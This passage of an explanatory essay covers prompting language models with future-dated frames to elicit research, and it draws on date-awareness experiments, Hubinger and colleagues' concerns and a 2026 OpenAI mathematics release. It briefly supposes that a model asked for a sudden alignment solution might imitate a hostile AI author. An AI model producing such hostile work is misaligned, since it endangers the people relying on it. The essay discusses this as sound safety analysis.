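For chat models, developers can put the date in the system prompt and provide a search tool. This mainly helps when the frame is true, as with a news article from last week. Turning search on worked for Karpathy, but Gemini sometimes treated even correct search results as a simulation.

Training can make a date in the system prompt more effective. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 on ordinary conversations, after which it correctly stated the year given in a new system prompt 50.7% of the time. Its accuracy nearly doubled when the training conversations also included a system prompt that gave the year, but its verb tenses still barely changed.

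Changing the years inside the training conversations had a larger effect on tense, at least for the near future. When the researchers shifted every year forward to make 2041 the present, the model gave 2041 as the current year and its tenses implied 2040. With a target of 2058, its tenses implied 2050, and with a target of 2223, they implied 2022. Even with the 2041 target, the model's tenses across all the years tested fit the new date less well than when the researchers put that date in the prompt.

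Directly editing the model's parameters to change which tense goes with which year brought the year implied by the tenses within six years of the target in all eight cases. But the model still gave the current year as 2022 or 2023.

A developer could perhaps build a model that says the year is 2041 and writes accordingly. Such a model might continue a paper from that year more consistently, but it would have learned nothing about the intervening years. A search tool couldn't supply that information either. A user could fabricate search results from 2045, but would have to write the pages themselves, including any discoveries in them.

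### When more evidence backfires

The stronger the claims in a prompt, the less likely it is that the text comes from a genuine document. A model might treat the text as fiction, but it might also treat it as a prompt, which is a reasonable guess because the training data contains many prompts that people have posted online. Hubinger and colleagues note that an attempt to extract a prediction about a complete solution to alignment may be more probable than the solution itself. If the prompt contains glowing reviews of a textbook on that solution, a pure text predictor might write more of the prompt, perhaps another review, instead of the textbook.

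A second model could screen prompts and keep only those it can't distinguish from real documents. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this would work, because some things are much easier to check than to produce. Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Nobody has published the primes, but anyone could check them by multiplication. A real document from the future might contain them, but a user today can't supply them. The user could leave out all details that are hard to fake, but their absence may also look suspicious.

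They think it is more promising to have a model that recognises a prompt as a prompt but still predicts what would follow if its contents were real. Developers need something like this anyway, because a model that only continues its instructions is of little use. Post-training has largely solved the everyday version of this problem, so chat models now answer questions instead of adding more of them.

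Contradictions can lead a model to infer that a scenario is simulated. If a video subtly violates the laws of physics, the model may conclude that it comes from an animated film. A paper dated 2045 might contain a similar contradiction, such as a reference to an article from 2038 that cites one from 2041. A user who invents many details is likely to make such mistakes, so adding detail has risks as well as benefits.

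The characters in the text could also notice that their situation is strange and respond to it. Hubinger and colleagues imagine someone running a company by having a model predict interviews with Bill Gates. The questions might make it obvious that the answers were being used to run a company, and the predicted Gates could conclude that he was in a simulation. Jermyn's Alice is the world's best alignment researcher, so she would presumably notice such signs sooner than most people.

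Describing an author as exceptionally capable can also suggest that an AI wrote the text. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of prompts for an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990, the most likely players of such a game were exceptional humans, but in 2022, a sufficiently strong game almost certainly involved a computer. A prompt meant to evoke a brilliant person may therefore evoke an AI, and this becomes more likely as AI systems get better at research.

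In a small informal test, Hubinger and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 the title "The future of AI", and it wrote a bland article that it credited at the end to "an AI writer". When they put the byline at the start instead, the model named the author as Sophia. They suggest that the model might have inferred from its own text that an AI wrote the article. But post-training may have made it likely to describe itself as an AI, and Sophia is also the name of a well-known humanoid robot.

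Imitating an AI author need not make the research worse, since a model that imitates a strong chess program may play better than one that imitates a person. But a sudden solution to alignment may suggest that a hostile AI wrote it, which raises the same danger that Hubinger and colleagues see in predicting the real future. They add that a model doesn't need examples of such systems in its training data, only information that they could exist. They would therefore rather ask for something that humans could plausibly have written.

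### Belief and ability

Even if one of these remedies works completely and the model treats a paper as genuine work from 2045, the model still has to produce the result, because accepting that somebody has proved a theorem doesn't supply the proof.

If a model can prove 60 of 100 theorems at its best, a prompt that resembles a weak student's homework might lead it to prove only 40. A better frame could recover the other 20, but it couldn't help with the remaining 40, which the model can't prove with any prompt. For those, a model that treats the frame as real would probably write the most plausible proof it can, which for a hard theorem is usually wrong.

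The experiment closest to generating a future paper shows the same limit. In *Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History*, Li and Flanigan (2024) trained versions of GPT-2 on abstracts of language-processing papers from 2003 to 2019 and compared the models' predictions with abstracts from 2021. The best version adjusted each word's probability to follow the year-to-year trend in its use. A separate component controlled when to apply the adjustment, because without this control the model kept inserting fashionable terms where they made no sense.

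GPT-2 trained on all the years without dates was as uncertain about the content words in an abstract, on average, as if it had to choose among 102 equally likely words. The best version with dates reduced this to 82. A model can therefore learn something about next year's papers from trends in earlier ones.

Researchers in the field also judged abstracts without knowing which model wrote them, and rated the method as new in 50% of abstracts from the best version and 25% from the one without dates. Li and Flanigan report judging 100 abstracts per model, but nearly all the percentages for these two models are consistent with a sample of 12, so the evidence may be weaker than it looks. By "new" they mean close to recent research, and they state that the model cannot produce completely new topics or methods.

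One sample abstract proposes a way to detect relations between named people and places, then reports that it beats the best existing systems by a large margin. Nobody had built the system or run the experiment. The abstract has the right form for a paper from the near future, but the model could not check whether the claim was true.

GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and a modern model could do far more of the work behind an abstract. But the improvement would come from better training and more time to reason, because a frame can at most lead the model to use the ability it already has.

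### Asking for research directly

Users of post-trained models now mostly ask for research directly, without a frame. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and that each result took, on average, the equivalent of three hours of intensive computation in ChatGPT Pro. A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results had a version that a computer could check.

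OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland responded that such claims should count as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

If most of the proofs are correct, a model can do new mathematics without any story about where the mathematics came from. That makes a future-dated prompt less necessary, but it doesn't show whether one would help. OpenAI did not publish the prompts, so nobody outside the company can rule out that they contained some kind of frame. There is also no comparison in which the same model attempted the same problems under a heading dated 2045, so the effect of such a heading on the number of proofs is unknown. Unlike the pure text predictor in the original proposal, the model was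 trained to follow requests and had three hours to reason.
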